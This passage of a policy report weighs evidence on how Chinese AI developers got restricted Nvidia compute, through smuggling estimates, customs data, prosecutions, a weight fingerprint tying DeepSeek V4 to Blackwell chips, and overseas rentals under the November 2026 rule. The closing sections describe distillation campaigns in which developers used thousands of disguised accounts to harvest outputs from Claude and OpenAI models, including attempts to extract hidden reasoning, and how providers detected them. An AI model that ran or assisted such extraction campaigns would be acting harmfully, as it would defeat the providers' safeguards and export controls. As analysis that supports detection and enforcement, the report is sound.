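smuggled chips = dealers × chips per dealer ÷ share of chips that pass through dealers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It guessed that 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. This method gives an estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

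The blended range is narrower than either original range because Epoch AI averaged random draws from both. That is reasonable if the two estimates have independent errors. But the estimates share some cases, and the same researchers chose the assumptions for both, so the published range is probably somewhat too narrow.

Epoch AI adapted its dealer model from work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025). The researchers found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave quantities, server listings offered about 1,200 chips on average and card listings about 400, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

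ChinaTalk's figure for smuggled chips, which went into its national total, started from the CNAS estimate for 2024. The comparison below uses Epoch AI's versions of all three estimates, with 90 percent ranges in brackets:

| Smuggled into China | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
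| Chips, total | – | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) |
| H100-equivalents, total | – | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 47 percent higher in computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells. The two chip counts roughly agree, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates build on CNAS's work.

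Counts based on documents that name individual chips are much smaller than the national estimates, which depend mostly on allegations and guesses about unobserved activity. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These totals are minimums because C4ADS counted only chips that the records mentioned explicitly.

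Another allegation could change those estimates considerably. The news site The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 chips into China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. That is more than all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined, though some chips may be counted in both. Reuters couldn't verify the allegation.

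### What trade records add

Customs data offer a check that doesn't depend on informants. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, which is $3.2 billion more than the $0.6 billion of exports Malaysia recorded.

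Smuggling could explain why China records servers from Malaysia that Malaysia doesn't record, because a smuggler has more reason to lie when leaving Malaysia than when entering China. The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* describes 30 servers with advanced AI chips that customs officers found at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026. The exporter had declared them as electronic components to avoid needing a permit. If such a shipment got through and the Chinese importer declared it correctly, only China would record it as servers. But Malaysia didn't control these chips until 2025, so smugglers had less reason to lie in the first of the two years. Malaysian customs also hasn't said where the seized servers were going.

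Lawful trade can produce the same mismatch. If a server made in Malaysia reaches China through Singapore, China may record Malaysia as its origin while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Similarly, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes that goods passing through Hong Kong traditionally pushed recorded American imports from China above China's recorded exports to the United States. Countries also usually count freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports, although this could explain only a small part of a sixfold difference.

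Customs categories are also broad. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier. But the category covers laptops as well as AI servers, and many of the servers may have stayed in Malaysian data centres. China's imports from Malaysia could include servers without restricted chips.

If the whole $3.2 billion trade gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the central estimate, at the price per unit of computing power in Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case. Black-market prices are often one and a half to two times as high, which would reduce the total to between 90,000 and 120,000. Some of these chips could also be the ones missing from Megaspeed's sites, so adding the trade gap to the other totals could count them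 twice.

### What prosecutions document

Court cases give more detail but cover fewer chips. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that on 19 March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of Super Micro and two colleagues. Prosecutors allege that in 2024 and 2025 they diverted servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, using false documents and dummy equipment to fool inspectors. The charges concern $2.5 billion of servers sold to a front company. The indictment alleges that most of the front company's servers went to China, but it explicitly identifies only $510 million worth, shipped in April and May 2025, as having reached China.

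At the same price, $510 million buys about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for several large training runs. The arrests came at least ten months after those shipments, by which time a developer could have trained a model, released it and started on the next one.

In October 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer, an American supplier, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers. The indictment traces one shipment of 27 servers, worth $7.6 million, to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer in China. These are still allegations. The best-established quantity is far smaller. The company Hao Global is believed to have got 1,776 H100s into China, according to a plea deal that Epoch AI cites.

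Totals in enforcement announcements can mislead because they often include chips that never arrived. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, as covering at least $160 million of exports and attempted exports. Other countries' courts may not examine the export. Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, so its prosecutors have charged people with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The courts there could convict them without establishing where the servers went.

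Investigations can also take years without reaching court. US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed for over two years when the government put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

Serial numbers sometimes give a faster answer. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre in November 2026. Its manufacturer, Gigabyte of Taiwan, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received the rack as a sample in late 2025. This is good evidence that someone brought these chips into China, but it doesn't connect them with any model.

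### The Blackwell claim about DeepSeek

In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Its unnamed sources described companies that set up servers in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them, waited for an inspection, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China in parts. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such data centres and thought the scheme far-fetched, but that it followed up every tip. DeepSeek didn't respond publicly.

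In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, which were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official didn't explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek again did not respond. DeepSeek had named the chips it used to train V3, but it did not name those used for V4 when it released that model in April.

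DeepSeek's silence is weak evidence that it had smuggled chips. It might have been hiding them, but it might also have been protecting a foreign company it rented from or avoiding embarrassment at home, where Beijing wants developers to buy Chinese chips. The two news reports may not be independent, since The Information's sources and the official could have relied on the same intelligence. Neither report included a purchase record, photograph or serial number.

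The official claimed both that DeepSeek used Blackwells and that the chips were in China. If both claims are true, smuggling is by far the most likely explanation. If only the first is true, DeepSeek may have rented the chips abroad, which the US government tolerated in practice at the time.

### A fingerprint in the weights

Technical evidence for the first claim appeared on 12 November 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, found that published weights can preserve a trace of the type of chip they were created on. Kasanmascheff explains the method in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

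Before training, software fills the model with random-looking starting values. A generator produces them from a number called the seed, and the same seed and settings always give the same values. PyTorch, the most common software for this, divides the work among many parallel workers on the chip, whose number depends on how many processing units the chip has. The chip therefore determines where each value goes in the model. In DePue's simplified example, with 48 workers, one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while with 40 workers it fills positions 1, 41 and 81.

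Training later changes nearly all of these numbers. But a model's vocabulary usually includes some tokens that never occur in the training data, and the weights for those tokens can keep their starting values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values. A search that large will turn up some close matches by chance, so he tested the best candidates on weights he had left out of the search. He calculated that the strongest accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above chance. The matches for the six models he linked to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above chance.

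The number of processing units distinguishes three groups of Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*:

| Processing units | Nvidia chips | DeepSeek models that match |
|---|---|---|
| 132 | Hopper | V3 |
| 148 | B200 and B300 | V4 Flash |
| 152 | GB200 and GB300 | V4 Pro |

DePue then ran the software on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4 Flash's weights bit for bit, and an H100 didn't. For V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to the Russian article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). A method that wrongly found Blackwell everywhere would have found it in V3 too. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that the method also gave the right answer for all 24 models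 whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

The evidence is weaker for V4 Pro, the more capable model. DePue matched its layout by calculation but didn't test it on a physical chip. AMD's MI300X can also reproduce the 148 and 152 layouts with about half of its processing units switched off. He ruled this out for V4 Flash by looking at fine numerical details but could only call it very unlikely for V4 Pro. Use of the MI300X would still be suspicious, since it also needs a licence for export to China.

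Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* adds that, as of mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and the public code didn't yet include the data for V4 Pro. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked his results, but he didn't name them, and both companies compete with DeepSeek. Still, anyone with a B300 and an H100 can repeat the main test on V4 Flash, so someone should quickly find any error in it.

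### What the fingerprint leaves open

The fingerprint identifies the chip that created the starting values, but a developer could create them on one machine and train on another. The match therefore "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training", according to the report as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The inference is reasonable because creating the starting values is normally the first step of the training program, and a developer has little reason to use a different type of chip for that step than for the rest of the run.

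V4's weights, like any model's, don't show where the chips were. The match with GB200 or GB300 chips may be slight evidence of renting, because manufacturers usually sell them in racks of 72 that are heavier and harder to move than ordinary servers. But the rack in Shanghai shows that someone managed to move one there.

DePue's report also estimates that training V4 Pro took about 3,000 Blackwells two to three months. The estimate is based on the model's size and training data, and the fingerprint doesn't confirm it. It is consistent with the GPU-hours calculated earlier for B300s, which 3,000 chips would have completed in 47 days at 35 percent utilisation or 79 days at 21 percent. DePue and his colleagues said they weren't confident in their chip counts. If this one is about right, the training needed the equivalent of roughly 7,000 H100s, or about 1 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate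 for smuggling. Even the low end of Epoch's estimate would leave plenty of chips for DeepSeek, so the national total shows only that the accusation is feasible.

A developer whose model matches Hopper may still have used restricted chips. The H100, H200 and H800 all have the same layout, so the method can't distinguish a smuggled H100 from a lawful H800. A developer may also continue training an old model on new chips, and most of the old fingerprint would remain. The latest models that DePue tested from Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese companies match Hopper, but the match doesn't show how their developers got the chips.

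The method may not work for long now that developers know about it. They can delete the unused weights before publication, overwrite them, or create the starting values on an ordinary processor.

### Formats, code and outputs

Other software clues are weaker. MXFP4, a format that stores each weight in four bits, is some evidence of Blackwell because Blackwell chips can calculate in it directly and Hopper chips can't. But MXFP4 is an open standard that newer chips from AMD and Huawei also support. Developers can also convert weights after training, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in MXFP4 after training it on H100s.

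Similarly, code written for a particular chip doesn't prove that the developer trained its model on that chip. Developers publish code so that others can run their models, and many of those users are outside China and have Blackwells. Code optimised for Blackwell may therefore reflect the users' hardware. Likewise, DeepSeek's tests of V4's software on Huawei chips don't prove that it trained the model on them.

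A model's answers can also carry signs of the chip that produced them. Different chips round and add numbers in slightly different ways, which occasionally changes the next token. By sending carefully chosen inputs, researchers can sometimes infer what type of chip is producing the answers. This can reveal whether a cloud provider is using the hardware it advertises, but not how the model was trained, because the rounding happens on whatever chip is running the finished model. If DeepSeek serves V4 on Huawei chips, the answers will show signs of Huawei chips no matter which chips were used to train it.

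### Buildings and electricity

Satellite images can show a data centre's size, cooling equipment and power supply. They work best for very large sites, but the alleged cluster is small. A rack of 72 GB300s draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so 3,000 of the chips would need 42 racks and about 6 megawatts before cooling, which part of one ordinary data centre could provide.

The alleged location makes satellite images even less useful. Huawei already has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, filled with its own Ascend chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. DeepSeek also plans to install Ascend chips in the region. A new building or a rise in electricity use there is therefore likely whether or not DeepSeek has any Blackwells. Satellite images would be more useful abroad, where they could show that a data centre was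 too small to hold the many chips recorded as delivered to it, or had too little power to run them.

### Checking where chips are

Most of these traces appear long after the chips have moved. A location check would find them sooner by having each chip prove roughly where it is. In the usual proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into it, and the server measures the delay. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which limits how far away the chip can be:

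maximum distance = 200 kilometres × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. The Chinese mainland is about twice as far away, so the chip can't be there. A slow response proves much less, since network congestion also causes delays, and a smuggler can disconnect the chip. Regulators would have to treat repeated slow or missing responses as grounds for an inspection.

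Such checks would address a weakness in current inspections. The Super Micro defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy equipment, and the scheme that The Information described depended on moving servers after an inspection. Dummy servers couldn't sign a reply, and regulators could repeat the check every day at little cost.

In late 2026 location checks were still mainly a policy proposal. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) says that American policymakers increasingly see them as a good way to detect smuggling, and introduces a CSET report on how much they would help. The November 2026 export rule tackles smuggling by requiring licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil (ChinaTalk, *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*). Even a working system of location checks would cover only chips that support it, and the hundreds of thousands already in China are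 unlikely to respond to checks. It also couldn't show a regulator which model a chip had helped to train.

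## Trace rented computing power abroad

A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese developer was renting would also pass a location check, because it would be where its owner said it was. Renting lets a developer use hardware that it can't lawfully buy, and only data and finished weights have to cross the Chinese border.

### How a rental works

Several companies usually stand between Nvidia and the developer. Because the chip rules also cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, a non-Chinese company normally buys the servers and installs them in a data centre that it owns or leases. A subsidiary of the developer signs the contract for computing time. The developer then sends its data and training software there, trains the model and copies the weights back to China.

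The Wall Street Journal described one such rental in a June 2025 article, which Mint republished. In early March, four engineers from an unnamed Chinese AI company flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The 60 drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. Its engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program in China, because large changes would be difficult once the data was abroad. They flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

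The company had used the same data centre since July 2024, at first through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began to check more strictly who was using the chips, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead. The new entity in Kuala Lumpur had three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The year before, the engineers had packed all the drives in one suitcase, but this time they split them between four to avoid attention at customs.

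The owner of the servers can be a purely financial investor. A director at a Malaysian family office told the reporters that he had put $5 million into a fund that leased out AI servers. The fund found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers and placed them in a Malaysian data centre.

### What 300 servers could train

The article gives neither the type of chip nor the number per server. Eight per server is the usual design, which would make 2,400 chips. If they were H100s running at 35 percent utilisation, as in the V3 calculation, thirty days would yield:

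2,400 × (30 × 24 × 3,600) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.35 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Other assumptions change the result considerably:

| Assumed chip and utilisation | FLOP in 30 days | Days needed for V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| A100 at 35 percent | 0.7 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| H100 at 20 percent | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 80 |
| H100 at 35 percent | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 46 |
| B200 at 35 percent | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 20 |

The engineers left in March and were back by June, so the job probably lasted three months at most. In that time, the H100s in the worked example could have supplied twice the compute of V3's pretraining, or two thirds of V4 Pro's. The amount of data the engineers brought home is also consistent with a large model. V3's 671 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about 670 gigabytes.

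### Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek

Larger companies also rent computing power abroad. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a November 2025 Financial Times story carried by the Irish Times, cites two people with direct knowledge who said Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asia. The sources said offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip. Chinese companies typically leased data centres owned and operated by non-Chinese companies. Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance responded to the newspaper.

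Will DePue's finding that Alibaba's latest models match Hopper chips is consistent with these accounts but can't confirm them.

Chinese companies are not allowed to take private data out of the country, so a developer has to adapt a model to a Chinese client's records within China. This restriction doesn't prevent the developer from pretraining on public text abroad.

The newspaper's sources described DeepSeek as an exception that trained its models in China, on a large Nvidia cluster it had built up before the export bans. If they are right, DeepSeek can't have rented Blackwells abroad to train V4. But their account doesn't cover any Blackwells, because those chips didn't exist when DeepSeek built that cluster. The sources may have known only about the older cluster.

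### Why renting leaves so little evidence

Court files supplied much of the detail about chip smuggling. Renting computing power abroad was mostly lawful under the rules as the government enforced them, so prosecutors had little reason to investigate it, and no indictment lists the rented servers. A model's weights also don't show where the chips used to train it were located.

Cloud companies know, or could find out, how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, but they don't publish totals. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their computing power served companies headquartered in China, and none gave a figure. Even less is known about the smaller specialist providers. Their contracts may name only a local subsidiary or a reseller, so an honest total could still be too low.

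### How much Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk estimates that chips used remotely amount to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest known project in the estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. ChinaTalk combines ranges for the known projects with ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, then applies a multiplier to allow for unreported rentals. There is little evidence for setting this multiplier, as with the one for undetected smuggling.

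King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, she started from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services left about 16 million, and subtracting the chips reserved for leading American developers left 11 million. Further deductions brought the total to about 9 million. Chinese companies could reach that number only by renting every chip on the market, so it is hardly a plausible estimate. Her lower bound of 670,000 adds up the rentals that journalists and companies have reported, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to that.

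The two studies roughly agree, but both depend on many of the same news reports. Electricity offers a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when the company reported 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. At that ratio, the chips in ChinaTalk's central estimate would need about 1.1 gigawatts. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia together had nearly 2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in mid-2025, according to a property firm's count reported in Mint, but that covers every customer and every kind of computing. If most of the rented chips are in those four countries, Chinese companies must hold a very large share of the region's capacity. The central estimate is still possible, because building has been fast and some of the chips are elsewhere, but the top of ChinaTalk's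 range is hard to believe for 2025.

Some of this rented capacity serves users outside China, and no published figure separates that work from training. The Malaysian case shows that a company can train a model from China on chips abroad. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use the chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending signals over long distances. This objection is weak because the chips, which exchange data constantly during training, can all sit in one building, and the developer in China only has to send instructions and read the results. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the article. Distance would matter if a developer spread one run across several countries.

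To explain a single model's strength, an investigator needs to know which developer held which lease, and when. The uncertainty in the total computing power rented abroad hardly matters, because just one percent of ChinaTalk's estimate, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, could pretrain V4 Pro in roughly a month.

### Who holds the evidence

The records exist, but different organisations hold them in different countries:

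| Holder | Useful records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre and cloud operators | Contracts, invoices, type of chip and hours used per account | The account may belong to an intermediary |
| Nvidia and server makers | Serial numbers, delivery addresses, audits of users | They show where servers went more reliably than who used them |
| Company registers | Directors, shareholders and parent companies | Local directors and offshore parents can hide the real owner |
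| Tax authorities | Payments from the local subsidiary to the operator | Usually confidential |
| Network carriers | Amount and timing of traffic between the data centre and China | Encryption hides the content, and drives can travel by air |
| Customs and energy regulators | Chip imports, electricity use | They describe whole sites, with many customers |

Network traffic is limited evidence that a developer trained a model abroad. Sending out 80 terabytes of training data at one gigabit per second would take about a week, but a developer can avoid that transfer by carrying the data on drives in suitcases or by downloading public text directly to the foreign site. Bringing back weights the size of V3's would take an hour and a half at the same speed, and that transfer is small enough to blend in with ordinary business traffic.

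Company registers helped the reporters find the Kuala Lumpur entity in the Malaysian case. A register shows that a company exists, but an investigator still needs the operator's contract to learn how many chips the company rented.

Customer checks could fill much of this gap. The November 2026 rule requires chip exporters to obtain records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control those customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide for Chinese companies by the law firm AnJie Broad, goes further and recommends finding out who asked for the training, who decides what the job involves and who receives the finished model. To help explain a model's strength, an operator would also need to record the type and number of chips,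 the dates and the GPU-hours. An investigator could then compare those hours with the compute estimated from the published weights.

Host governments may collect some of this information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

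### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the site will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. If a data centre later starts providing that much power to such a company, the owner or operator needs a licence. The bureau decides each application case by case.

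The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so roughly 750 H100s reach the threshold. On the assumptions above, the Malaysian company's 2,400 chips would have totaled about three times the threshold.

A data centre can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between linked sites that share work. Using an intermediary doesn't avoid the rule either, because it covers customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). If a data centre refuses to supply information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of the prohibited use.

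But 750 H100s could still repeat V3's pretraining in about five months at V3's utilisation. A developer might also rent smaller amounts at several unlinked sites. That would be awkward for one large pretraining run, but it would suit experiments, which use most of a developer's research compute. AnJie Broad finds it unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers of a data centre together. Ten companies renting 100 H100s each would exceed it only if their rentals were counted together.

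Data centres that already provided more than the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS confirmed the date for some operators in guidance on 1 December, according to Feng. AnJie Broad stresses that an operator must have the licence by then, and that a pending application isn't enough. Existing rentals can continue until that date.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social media site. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could therefore keep large numbers of chips abroad for such systems. The same chips can train a language model, so an operator would have to watch what ran on them.

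### The rule as a test

If rented chips mattered, developers that lose them should slow down more than developers that never used them. An investigator can compare the two groups:

effect of losing rented chips = extra delay among renters − extra delay among non-renters

Suppose the time between flagship models grows from six months to twelve among renters and from six to eight among the others. Two months of the renters' six-month delay would then have a cause that affected everyone, and the lost rentals would account for the other four. It would also help to measure each model's lag on a capability index, since a developer can keep to its schedule by releasing a weaker model.

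Moonshot and Alibaba are among the developers that rent computing power abroad, according to Paul Triolo. Even if DeepSeek trained its models in China, it is a poor comparison for them. Its releases are irregular, with sixteen months between V3 and V4, so one late model would show little. Nvidia also stopped shipping H200s to China the same month the rule took effect, which removed a source of chips for developers training there.

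Huawei's chips complicate the comparison further. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on them, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). If DeepSeek tries again and has similar trouble, its delay could hide the rule's effect on the renters. A renter that turns to Huawei because it has lost its foreign chips may have the same trouble, but the rule would be the underlying cause.

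### The first delays

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter said American companies' safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The same person thought the new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

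The rule can explain little of the delay up to November, because it took effect on November 19th and allowed existing rentals to continue, and a model due that month should have been nearly finished by then. A further delay into 2027 could be due to the rule, especially if providers withdrew before the deadline. Suppliers were already reacting, with Nvidia telling its partners to stop delivering servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, which cites the Financial Times.

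GLM-5.5 may also be late because it is big. Z.ai designed it with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which the company built on an existing model and released in late November. By Kyle Chan's reasoning, obstacles to distillation should delay intermediate releases such as GLM-5.4 first, while a compute shortage should delay new flagships. The releases so far fit a compute shortage better, but one late model is too little evidence to rule out the account of the person who spoke to Reuters, who partly blamed distillation safeguards.

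The evidence on Moonshot is only a forecast. The company rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers, according to a person with knowledge of its operations cited by The Business Times. The person said Moonshot expected the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it lost all its foreign access, and that providers in China couldn't make up the shortfall. If that happened, Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027. No delay would be visible yet, because K3 came out in July 2026 and the usual schedule would put K4 in January 2027.

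Moonshot's behaviour is somewhat better evidence than the forecast. GSMinfo reports that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for access to Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre. If that sum was a rental fee, it would have bought the equivalent of 50 to 100 million H100-hours at $1.50 to $3.00 each, or 6 to 13 times what V4 Pro's pretraining would have needed on H800s. The company has also looked for more computing power in Europe, where providers would need a licence above the same threshold, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

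The effects of blocked distillation and lost rentals are hard to separate because many of the same companies face both. Anthropic has accused Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of distilling its models, and at least the first two also rent a lot of computing power abroad. A developer that rented many chips and did not distil would make a cleaner comparison, but outsiders can't identify one with confidence. Timing may help more, because American companies were already blocking suspected distillation by September 2026, whereas existing rentals can run until 17 February 2027. If renters keep updating their existing models after that date but fall behind on new pretraining runs, lost compute will be the more likely cause.

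## Check the teacher's records and what copied outputs could add

American companies began blocking suspected distillation because of what they saw in their own records. Those records are the best evidence that a developer collected a rival's outputs, but how much the outputs improved the student model has to be estimated separately.

### What a provider can see

The provider of a closed model can see each customer's account, payment method, network address and questions, along with the technical details of each request (metadata). Nobody else can see all of this together. Semafor reports that OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to look for customers who score its models' answers, try to extract the models' hidden reasoning or generate large amounts of training text.

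One account's prompts are rarely enough to show that someone is copying a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks its model, Claude, to act as an expert data analyst. One customer could have many reasons to send it. But when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill, someone is probably collecting training data.

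### The campaigns Anthropic and OpenAI reported

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 disguised accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for more than 150,000, or about 1 percent of the total.

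The evidence linking the accounts to a company varies in strength. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it relied on metadata, shared infrastructure and a comparison with the company's product plans. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

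In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) cites a letter in which Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put the count for Alibaba at 151 million from May to July. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. If that count was complete, the September figure implies at least 2.2 million a day after 5 June. Either Alibaba sped up after Anthropic wrote its letter, or Anthropic later linked more accounts to it.

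The September report covered seven Chinese developers. Besides describing data collection, Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. If so, anyone who tested those models through the developers' services may sometimes have been measuring Claude. CAISI avoided this problem with DeepSeek's V4 Pro by running the published weights on its own servers.

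OpenAI's figures are much smaller than Anthropic's, but the two aren't comparable because OpenAI counted only requests with a particular extraction pattern, while Anthropic counted every exchange it attributed to a developer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and found related activity among more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. The company attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but couldn't tell whether everyone involved was working together.

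### Evidence from Chinese documents

Reuters reporters looked for evidence that didn't come from the providers by reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times, November 2026). The documents describe using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. They also describe software that automates the work.

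In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

This is good evidence that the practice is widespread, since the researchers published it themselves and had no reason to invent it. But it is weak evidence about any flagship model, because a university project with 10,750 examples doesn't show that Alibaba or DeepSeek used the method at scale in the models that worry US officials.

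### From exchanges to tokens

To estimate how much training data a campaign could have produced, an investigator can multiply:

training tokens = exchanges × tokens per exchange × share kept for training

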